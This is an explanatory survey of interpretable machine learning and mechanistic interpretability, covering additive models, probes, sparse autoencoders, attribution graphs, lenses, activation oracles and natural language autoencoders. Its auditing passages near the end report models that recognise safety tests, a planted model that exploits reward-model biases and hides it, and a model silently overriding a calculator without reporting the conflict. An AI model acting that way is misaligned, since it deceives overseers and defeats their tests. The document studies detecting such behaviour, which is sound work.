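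Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their additive model showed the asthma effect again. It also gave lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* explains that nobody noticed the chest pain problem in the 1990s because the earlier method produced no rule about it. The heart rate curve revealed a different fault. The dataset recorded a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

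Doctors who find such a curve can delete it, so that asthma has no effect on the score, or redraw it so that asthma raises the score. Neither edit requires retraining. But they can't learn from the records how much asthma should raise the score, because the records include few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its use. Caruana (2022) notes that the original model is right for an insurer, who wants to predict deaths under the care patients receive.

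Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects, because adding or removing a correlated feature can change a curve, just as it can change the weight on vaccination in Lipton's flu example.

They also compared accuracy on a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not.

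| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (opaque) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (opaque) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

Making the model readable barely reduced its accuracy here. However, the readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study in full. For that model, Caruana and colleagues list the terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, such as 19 hospital stays in the past year. These contributions are exact, but a doctor sees only a small part of the model at a time.

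### Prototypes and concepts

These designs need features that are meaningful individually, which single pixels are not. For images, Rudin describes a prototype network, nicknamed "This looks like that". During training, the network selects patches of training images that are typical of each class, such as the head or throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely parts of it resemble these prototypes and taking a weighted sum of the similarities. The prototypes are therefore part of the calculation, and Rudin reports roughly the same accuracy as the original black-box networks. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, and a person can't easily read that part. A viewer may see that two patches match without knowing whether the match is based on colour or texture.

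A concept bottleneck model, a design from 2020, makes its predictions in two stages, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write as

x → c → y

In a two-stage model, the first stage turns the raw input x into scores c for concepts that people have named, and the second predicts the outcome y from those scores alone, often with a linear formula. A lender could use the first stage to score bank statements for concepts such as "regular salary" and "frequent overdrafts", and the second to compute the risk. If the model missed a salary, the loan officer could correct that concept's score and recompute the risk.

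Training requires people to label examples with the concepts as well as the outcomes, and a fixed list of concepts may leave out something important. The scores can also carry information unrelated to the concepts they are named after, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the "regular salary" score might rise slightly for certain postcodes because that improves the prediction, and the score's name would then mislead the loan officer.

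### Rudin's case against explained black boxes

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not make high-stakes decisions with black boxes and post hoc explanations. An explanation that matched the model everywhere could replace it, so any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and users can't be sure which.

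Even an explanation that reproduces every output can give the wrong reasons. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a simple formula that uses race could closely match a risk score that does not use it. Rudin argues that the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Other explanations leave out too much. In one example, the saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" highlight nearly the same parts of a photograph of a dog.

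Black boxes also cause practical problems. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to take it into account themselves, but some may not realise they need to. COMPAS also requires more than 130 factors to be entered, so a typing error rate of 1% would put at least one mistake in more than half of all forms.

The argument about faithfulness works best against explanations that imitate the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true. For instance, the lender can run the network again to verify that the applicant would have passed with less debt. Rudin objects that such statements don't help people combine the score with facts outside the database. COMPAS is also an imperfect example of an opaque model, because Rudin believes people could read it if the vendor published it.

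Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would make organisations report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. Firms have reasons to resist, since they would struggle to charge for a list of three rules, and good interpretable models take more computing and expert time to build. The ban would achieve little if equally accurate interpretable models were rare.

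### Why a simple model may exist

Rudin expects them to be common because of what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. Many datasets allow many different models of nearly equal accuracy. These form the Rashomon set:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the class of models under consideration, L measures error, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the extra error the user will tolerate.

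*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) developed the theory that links large Rashomon sets to simple models. Suppose every complicated model has a simple one within some small distance δ. For example, a short tree might give nearly the same predictions as a deep one. If the Rashomon set contains every model within δ of some complicated model, it must contain that model's simple neighbour. A larger set is likely to include more simple models.

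Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* that noise makes the set of good models large. Two borrowers with identical files may have different outcomes because one later loses a job. No model can predict that from the file, and a complicated model that fits such chance events in the training data does worse on new borrowers.

They test the idea on loan data that FICO released for a competition in 2018. FICO had asked for explanations of black boxes because the organisers didn't expect a readable model to be as accurate. Seven types of model, including boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, were right between 69.7% and 73.8% of the time. A readable additive model was the most accurate, and a decision tree with seven leaves reached about 72%.

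The models were similarly accurate but relied on different variables. Scrambling the values of one debt measure raised the error of logistic regression by 23% but did not affect the best additive model's. A feature attribution for one good model is therefore weak evidence about why people default. Some algorithms list every sparse tree within the tolerance, so a lender could also pick the fairest one.

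*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) restricts the theory to noisy problems. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so image recognition has little noise and added complexity can keep improving accuracy. Very complicated networks dominate both image and language tasks. The theory also fails if no simple model comes close to the complicated ones in accuracy.

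### How much accuracy is lost on tables of data

Independent comparisons are less favourable to readable models than the FICO result. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods on many datasets with Elo ratings, as in chess. The strongest version of the EBM scored 1292, compared with 1532 for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree method, and 1569 for the best neural network. A gap of 400 points means an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). By the same formula, LightGBM would beat the EBM about 80% of the time.

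But the losses are often small. On average, the best method for each dataset had 14.4% less error than the EBM and 8.3% less than LightGBM. A 14.4% reduction would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.83. Whether that gain justifies a black box depends on the decision and on whether a readable model would let people find faults that don't show up in the test score.

The performance gap between simple and complex models varies by dataset, and this variation matters more than the average gap. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees, scored 0.72. On another, they scored 0.48 and 0.94, and a decision tree scored 0.84. Noise does not fully explain this variation. XGBoost scored only 0.64 on a third dataset, which might suggest noise, but the decision tree scored 0.45 and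 logistic regression 0.22. Rudin would reply that linear formulas and conventional trees are too crude to represent readable models in general. *XNNTab*'s own readable network scored 0.63 on that dataset.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives another reason for losses: additive models do badly when interactions among many features dominate. It finds that they are still competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

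No readable method is best everywhere. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, usually did best at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, there was no stable ranking. Models designed to be sparse took significantly longer to train.

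Black-box models for tables have also improved since 2025. Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, which can then make predictions for a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (2026) ranked 99 methods on 51 datasets, and one of these models, Kumo-Tabular, won 94.6% of its comparisons. Some researchers are trying to make this approach readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes GAMformer, which takes in a table and directly produces the curves of an additive model.

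### Language models built to be readable

A language model has no short list of meaningful inputs, so designers have to make its internal calculations readable. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) finds that models built this way typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each internal unit had few connections for a person to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they removed as many units as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. What remained, called a circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model of similar ability.

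One task was to close quoted text with the matching quotation mark. An early layer computes one signal that marks any opening quote and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later layer uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections.

Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average, and the model did close long nested lists incorrectly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the mechanism. However, they examined only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple,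 and each took a researcher about a day.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing than ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider them unlikely ever to match the most capable models. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse models alongside ordinary ones, with links that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing the quote signal in a sparse model changed which quotation mark the ordinary model was more likely to produce. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time, far more than in ordinary models.

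The company Guide Labs took a cheaper approach with *Steerling-8B* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters that it released in February. The model is a version of the concept bottleneck. Just before the output, it splits its internal state into three parts, and the score for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is the sum

score = labelled concepts + unlabelled concepts + remainder

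Madsen and colleagues built a language model and used software to label more than a trillion tokens of its training text with over 33,000 concepts. The model also learned three times as many unlabelled concepts on its own. Users can strengthen or suppress a concept to change what the model writes.

The added parts make up about 4% of the model's parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without these parts. The models that had them performed slightly worse, and the gap did not grow with model size. Most models comparable to Steerling-8B were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing, so the scores below do not isolate the effect of making it readable.

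| Model | Average on 7 tests, before instruction training | Average on 6 tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Madsen and colleagues describe the model as performing within about 10% of comparable models on average, but its gap to the stronger ones is larger, especially after instruction training.

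Steerling-8B is also only partly readable. Before instruction training, concepts, including unlabelled ones, accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to its output. Madsen and colleagues kept the non-concept part because removing it made the model noticeably less capable. The sum shows which concepts raised a word's score, but an ordinary opaque network determines which concepts are present. If the lender used such a model to read an applicant's file, the loan officer could see that "financial distress" had influenced the refusal letter, but not what in the network's calculations had activated that concept.

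## How do researchers read the inside of a neural network?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain opaque networks, like the one inside Steerling-8B, after training. They study the networks' internal parts and how these combine to produce behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as understood if people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict what it will do or to reach some other practical goal. The goals it lists include monitoring models for signs of dangerous behaviour, editing them precisely, and extracting what they have learned about the world.

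A neural network's mechanisms may be nothing like the methods people use. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Instead of adding the numbers and carrying, as a person would, it used a Fourier transform, which turns numbers into waves. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, for each one. Every layer reads this list and adds an adjustment to the numbers in it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score for each possible next token. The numbers at any stage are the model's activations. As with the parameters, anyone with the model file can read and change them, but it is hard to find out what they mean.

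Researchers usually can't interpret a network by checking what each neuron responds to, because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, which is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern across many neurons, rather than to a single neuron.

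Suppose the lender's language model had only two neurons to represent three facts about a bank statement:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Regular salary | 1 | 0 |
| Overdraft | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Gambling | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 goes up for a salary and down for an overdraft or gambling, so it doesn't represent any one of them. But later layers can recover a concept by multiplying the activations by that concept's row and adding the results. A statement with only an overdraft produces the activations (−0.5, 0.87). The reading for overdraft is then 1, and the other two readings are −0.5, which the model can ignore because they are negative. If the statement shows both a salary and an overdraft, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both drop to 0.5. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at once. This is true of most text,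 since any one document mentions only a small fraction of all possible concepts.

Some researchers now think single neurons are more useful than this account implies. In two recent posts, Goodfire describes neurons as "already clean". It found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's loss by only 2.9%, and that most neurons had a single role. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) replies that the choice of test text matters, because the field set out to explain behaviour in unexpected situations. A neuron that looks clean on ordinary text might not be clean on the unusual prompts that worry safety researchers.

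### Probes

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads one property off the activations. To build one for overdrafts, a developer collects bank statements with and without them, records the model's activations h for each, and fits the weights w and b in

chance of an overdraft = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

This is the same method as the lender's old formula, with activations in place of facts about the applicant. A cruder version, which Goodfire used on preference data, skips the fitting and subtracts one group's average activations from the other's.

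A probe needs so little computing that a firm could run it on every token a model processes. But the developer must already know what to look for and have labelled examples. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations. If the customers with overdrafts in the developer's examples also tend to gamble, the probe may partly be detecting gambling. Even a perfect probe shows only that the information is in the model, and the model may not use it.

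### Activation patching

Patching tests whether an activation affects the output. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which a model completes with "Austin", and the same prompt with Oakland, which it completes with "Sacramento". The researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the Oakland prompt and save its activations.
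2. Run it on the Dallas prompt, but at one layer and one token, replace the activations with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the output.

If the answer becomes "Sacramento", the activations at that point carry the information that separates the two prompts. Results are often partial, so it helps to express the effect as a share:

effect = (s_patched − s_Dallas) / (s_Oakland − s_Dallas)

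Here, s is the model's score for "Sacramento" minus its score for "Austin" in each run. An effect of 0 means the swap did nothing, and an effect of 1 means it changed the answer as much as changing the prompt would.

Repeating this at every layer and token maps where the information travels. A model with 80 layers needs 800 runs for a ten-token prompt, so researchers sometimes estimate the effects from gradients instead. The map reveals little about what the activations represent, because replacing all the activations at one point swaps everything the model has computed there, which may include the state, the city and the grammar of the sentence.

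### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and patching both start from a concept that the researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is supposed to find a model's concepts without that help. This separate network rewrites each list of activations h from its learned dictionary in two steps:

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

The list f gives the strength of each dictionary item, and ReLU turns any negative strength into zero. The columns of W₂ are the items themselves, each one a direction like the rows of the bank-statement table. ĥ is the rebuilt version of the activations. Training minimises

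L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalises the total strength of the items, which pushes most strengths to zero. Training also fixes the length of each item, because the network could otherwise lower the penalty by making the items longer and their strengths smaller. The dictionary has many more items than h has numbers, so that it can undo superposition.

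The items have no names after training, so a person or another language model has to label each one by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the index of its interpretability research, the company extracted interpretable items from a one-layer model in October 2023. In May 2024, it did the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, and some of the items appeared relevant to safety.

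The dictionary may not match the concepts the model uses. In the bank-statement example, a customer with both a salary and an overdraft requires two items, each at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. The combined direction (0.5, 0.87) also has length 1, so a single item for the combination would halve the penalty. If many customers have both, training can add that item. A researcher would then find "salaried customers with overdrafts" in the dictionary and might not realise that the model represents the two facts separately. The rebuilt activations also differ from the real ones, and the missing part has no label.

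### Tracing a computation from Dallas to Austin

A list of concepts doesn't show how a model gets from one to the next. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with diagrams called attribution graphs. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model might reach "Austin" by first working out that the state is Texas, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences in its training data.

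The researchers first built a more readable stand-in for the model. It replaces the neurons with 30 million dictionary items from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that learns to reproduce the output of the neurons in each layer. The reproduction is imperfect, so for each prompt they added an error term to cover the difference. They also copied the model's attention patterns, which control how information moves between tokens. They could then calculate how much each active item contributed to later items and to the output, delete the weak links, and group items with related meanings by hand.

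In the resulting graph, items for Dallas activate items for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital city. This group and the Texas group together promote "Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut alongside this two-step route, so the model seems to use both.

The graph describes the stand-in model, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing activations in the real model. They finalized their labels and groups before measuring the results.

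| Change to the model | What it wrote |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the Dallas items | Capitals of other states |
| Suppress the "say a capital" items | Words that are not capitals |
| Suppress the Texas items and activate the California items from the Oakland prompt | Sacramento |

Suppressing Dallas also weakened the Texas items but barely affected "say a capital", as expected from the graph. The California swap is the most convincing result, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce Sacramento. The model must have a later step that maps a state to its capital.

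Using this method, Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that the model plans ahead. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Items for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. The researchers found such items in about half of the poems they examined.

The researchers judged that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are successes. Even in those, the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Because the attention patterns are copied, the graphs can't show why the model drew on one earlier word rather than another. The graphs fall far short of the complete account of a model that early circuits researchers hoped for, but they are much stronger evidence about how the model reached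 a single answer than a list of influential words.

### Steering

Replacing Texas with California is a form of steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs in order to change what it writes. The simplest version adds a direction:

h ← h + αv

Here v is the direction for a concept and α is the strength. The direction can come from a dictionary item or from the difference between two averages. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent.

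Researchers can use steering to test a label. If adding the "overdraft" direction makes the lender's model mention overdrafts, the label is probably about right. Steering can also control a model without retraining it, although users can already do that more easily by asking for what they want in the prompt.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler tools?

In *AxBench*, published in January 2025, Wu, Arora and colleagues compared these ways of controlling a model, using 500 concepts and two of Google's Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model follow an instruction while working a given concept into the answer. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency, and a zero on any of the three made the overall score zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while steering with sparse autoencoders scored less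 than 0.2. Even the difference between two averages was slightly better than the autoencoders at steering, and far better at detecting whether a text contained the concept.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar disappointment in March 2025. It wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways the training examples did not cover. An ordinary probe on the activations was almost perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar requests. A probe limited to one dictionary item couldn't even fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 items could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The ordinary probe also did worse on the rebuilt activations than on the real ones, so the autoencoder had lost useful information. The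 team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, and by December, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it described a broader move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

The poor steering result may be partly due to choosing the wrong items. An item's label describes the texts that activate it, but an item can respond to a concept without making the model write about it. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025), Arad, Mueller and Belinkov kept only items that strongly affected the output. Steering then worked two to three times as well, which made it competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples.

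That does not change the autoencoders' poor result on the harmful-intent test, but both comparisons start with a concept that somebody has already named. If a developer has a name and some labelled examples for a concept, there is little reason to expect a general dictionary to beat a probe built to detect it. The better case for sparse autoencoders is that they can find things nobody thought to look for. Bhalla and colleagues used one this way to predict which behaviours preference training would strengthen.

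### The Jacobian lens

In 2026, researchers turned their attention to tools that translate activations into words. An older method, the logit lens, takes activations from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final layer's activations into word scores. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers may represent the same concept with a different direction.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, an Anthropic paper from July, corrects for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which here shows how a slight change in each activation at layer ℓ would change each activation at the final layer. The lens averages these matrices over a thousand prompts:

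J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over prompts, over every token position t, and over t and all later positions t′. The lens then treats everything between layer ℓ and the end of the model as one multiplication:

word scores = softmax(W · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to produce word scores, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activations tend to make the model write, now or later. The derivatives must be averaged across prompts, because those for a single prompt also reflect what the model is doing with the concept in that prompt.

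For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step prompts, swaps with randomly chosen alternatives produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The lens can also follow longer calculations. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the list at successively later layers.

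A word's appearance in the lens does not prove that the model is using it. The Anthropic researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the direction for Spanish with the one for French. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage, even though "Spanish" had appeared in the lens for that task too.

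A model can have information that doesn't appear in the lens. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a text whose lines are all about 46 characters long and break the new lines in roughly the right place. No character count appears in the lens while it does this, but one appears if someone asks for the line length. A safety team therefore can't rule out alarming computations just because none appear in the lens. The lens can also only show concepts that a single token can name, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

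Two refinements address the noise. *R-lens* holds parts of the calculation fixed when it takes the derivatives, so fewer errors build up on the way back through the layers. For the prompt "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it finds "basketball" at layer 4, while the original lens doesn't find it until layer 20. R-lens had no advantage on the smallest models tested, but its advantage grew with model size.

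Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) presented the J++ lens in *Circuits Updates* in October. The original lens averages over all token positions equally, including those with very noisy derivatives. J++ sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly serve to remove clusters that give poor results. J++ also adopts the R-lens changes and filters out spurious words. It still uses one matrix per layer, so it can replace the original lens directly. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

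*J-Lens* reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. On one measure, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers. Increasing the data from 30 text sequences to 150 made little difference, though the original work used a thousand. The method has so far succeeded mainly on large recent models, and it is unclear how useful it is for small ones.

### Activation oracles

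A lens gives a list of words, which someone still has to interpret. With an activation oracle, a researcher can ask a question such as "Is this statement true?" and get an answer in a sentence. The oracle is a copy of the language model with extra training that enables it to take activations as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by the question. At an early layer, they add the activation under study, v, to the oracle's own activation h at the placeholder:

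h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The scaling gives v the same size as h, so activations from different sources arrive at a consistent strength.

The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, such as to talk like a pirate. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text. In the largest group, it predicted the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. Researchers can make examples of this last kind from any text without labeling them.

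Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, 20 models each gave hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used activations. In another, models followed a coded instruction that they were trained not to reveal, and the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52%. But on one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that ignores activations and instead writes the start of a user's message, such as "The secret is", and lets the model finish it.

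*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that an oracle might answer correctly without learning anything about the model's processing, by reconstructing the text around an activation and answering from that. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this with facts that were not in the text. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people and then gave them prompts containing only a name. Oracles for the open models could name details such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku managed 35%. The oracles can therefore recover information that is not in the prompt, though not reliably. They also tend to answer whether or not there is good evidence, because their training does not teach them to express uncertainty.

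*Building Better Activation Oracles* also criticizes the training data and the word-prediction task. It proposes training on better conversations, text that the model under study wrote, and activations from several layers at once. According to the paper, the largest gains will probably come from a better task that needs no labels.

### Natural language autoencoders

Questions can put ideas into an oracle's answers. If a researcher asks whether a model has classed the user as Russian, the oracle can guess a plausible reply. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their method uses two copies of the model. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a short text z. The other, the reconstructor, has to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

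L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. This is the rebuilding error of a sparse autoencoder, with a few paragraphs of English in place of a list of dictionary items. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, earning more reward for texts that lead to better reconstructions.

Researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude. Without this stage, some early versions began producing garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. After full training, the reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. The texts could in theory contain a code that only the two copies can decode, but paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French barely affected the reconstructions.

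Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the carrot poem experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. At the line break, the verbaliser produced text about a rabbit. They edited the text to describe a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the text had captured something that affected the output.

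The same text referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. False details like this are common and did not become rarer with training. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than specific ones, and statements that recur across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers worked out these rules by checking claims about the prompt, but the claims they most want to rely on are about the model's internal reasoning, which they can't check in the same way.

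### Finding faults and auditing models

Most practical results so far concern developers and laboratories investigating odd behaviour. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Texts from the natural language autoencoder kept mentioning the language well before the model switched to it, as if the user were a native speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found prompts translated into English whose answers were still in the original language.

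In a second case, they gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's texts suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and used that instead of the calculator's. An attribution graph supported this, with an item for numbers ending in 91 outweighing one for numbers ending in 92. Neither tool would have been very convincing alone, because the autoencoder's texts contain invented details and the graph omits most of the computation.

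Laboratories also want to know whether a model recognises when it is being tested for safety, because it might behave better then than in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of such recognition in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it in writing. The figure was 26% on a standard programming benchmark and under 1% in real conversations. Because nobody can observe the true rate, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked that the measure moved in the right direction. It generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. It also rose when they steered the model towards treating the situation as a test, and fell when they steered it away. But on a test involving blackmail, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than could be identified from the model's written remarks. It is therefore more useful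 for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

A harder trial used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a planted fault. Its training data included a fictional study of the biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Later training taught it to exploit these biases, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent then had to find the common cause of the model's odd habits without seeing the training data. The agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but not their common cause.

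The best tool still missed the planted cause in more than 8 out of 10 attempts. It also takes too much computation for routine monitoring, since it writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads. Probes need far less computation, but someone has to know what to train them on. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on present-day safety work of this kind. For the planted fault, an ordinary search also worked very well when the agent had the right data. Agents that could search only the early training text often found the fictional study almost at once, and adding the autoencoder did not help them further.

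## How can one tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

Suppose the lender's compliance officer receives an explanation that gives debt as the main reason for a refusal. She has no known correct answer to check it against. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if we knew what mattered to the model, we would not need to estimate it.

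If she asks a credit expert whether the explanation makes sense, she learns only whether it is plausible. A model can reach the expert's answer for different reasons, and if it relies on something absurd, a faithful explanation will look wrong to the expert. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), 44% used this kind of check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge. Also, 44% said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a difficulty, and 24% either hadn't evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

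Researchers have therefore devised indirect tests. They change the model, the input or the training data in a way that should have a known effect on a faithful explanation, then check whether the explanation being tested shows that effect.

### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If an explanation stays the same when a researcher replaces the weights with random numbers, it doesn't describe what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on image networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomising the weights layer by layer from the last back to the first. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and compared the resulting saliency maps with those from networks trained on the correct labels.

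Plain gradients and GradCAM, which produces a coarse heat map from gradients at a late layer, changed a great deal under both tests, as they should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed even when every layer was random. Its maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a filter that outlines objects without using any model. A developer who saw a crisp outline of a bird might conclude that the network had recognised the bird, even though an untrained network would have given nearly the same outline.

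With integrated gradients, the signs of the map's values soon lost any relation to those in the original map, but the bird remained visible after several layers had been randomised. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a baseline, so the image remains visible in the map.

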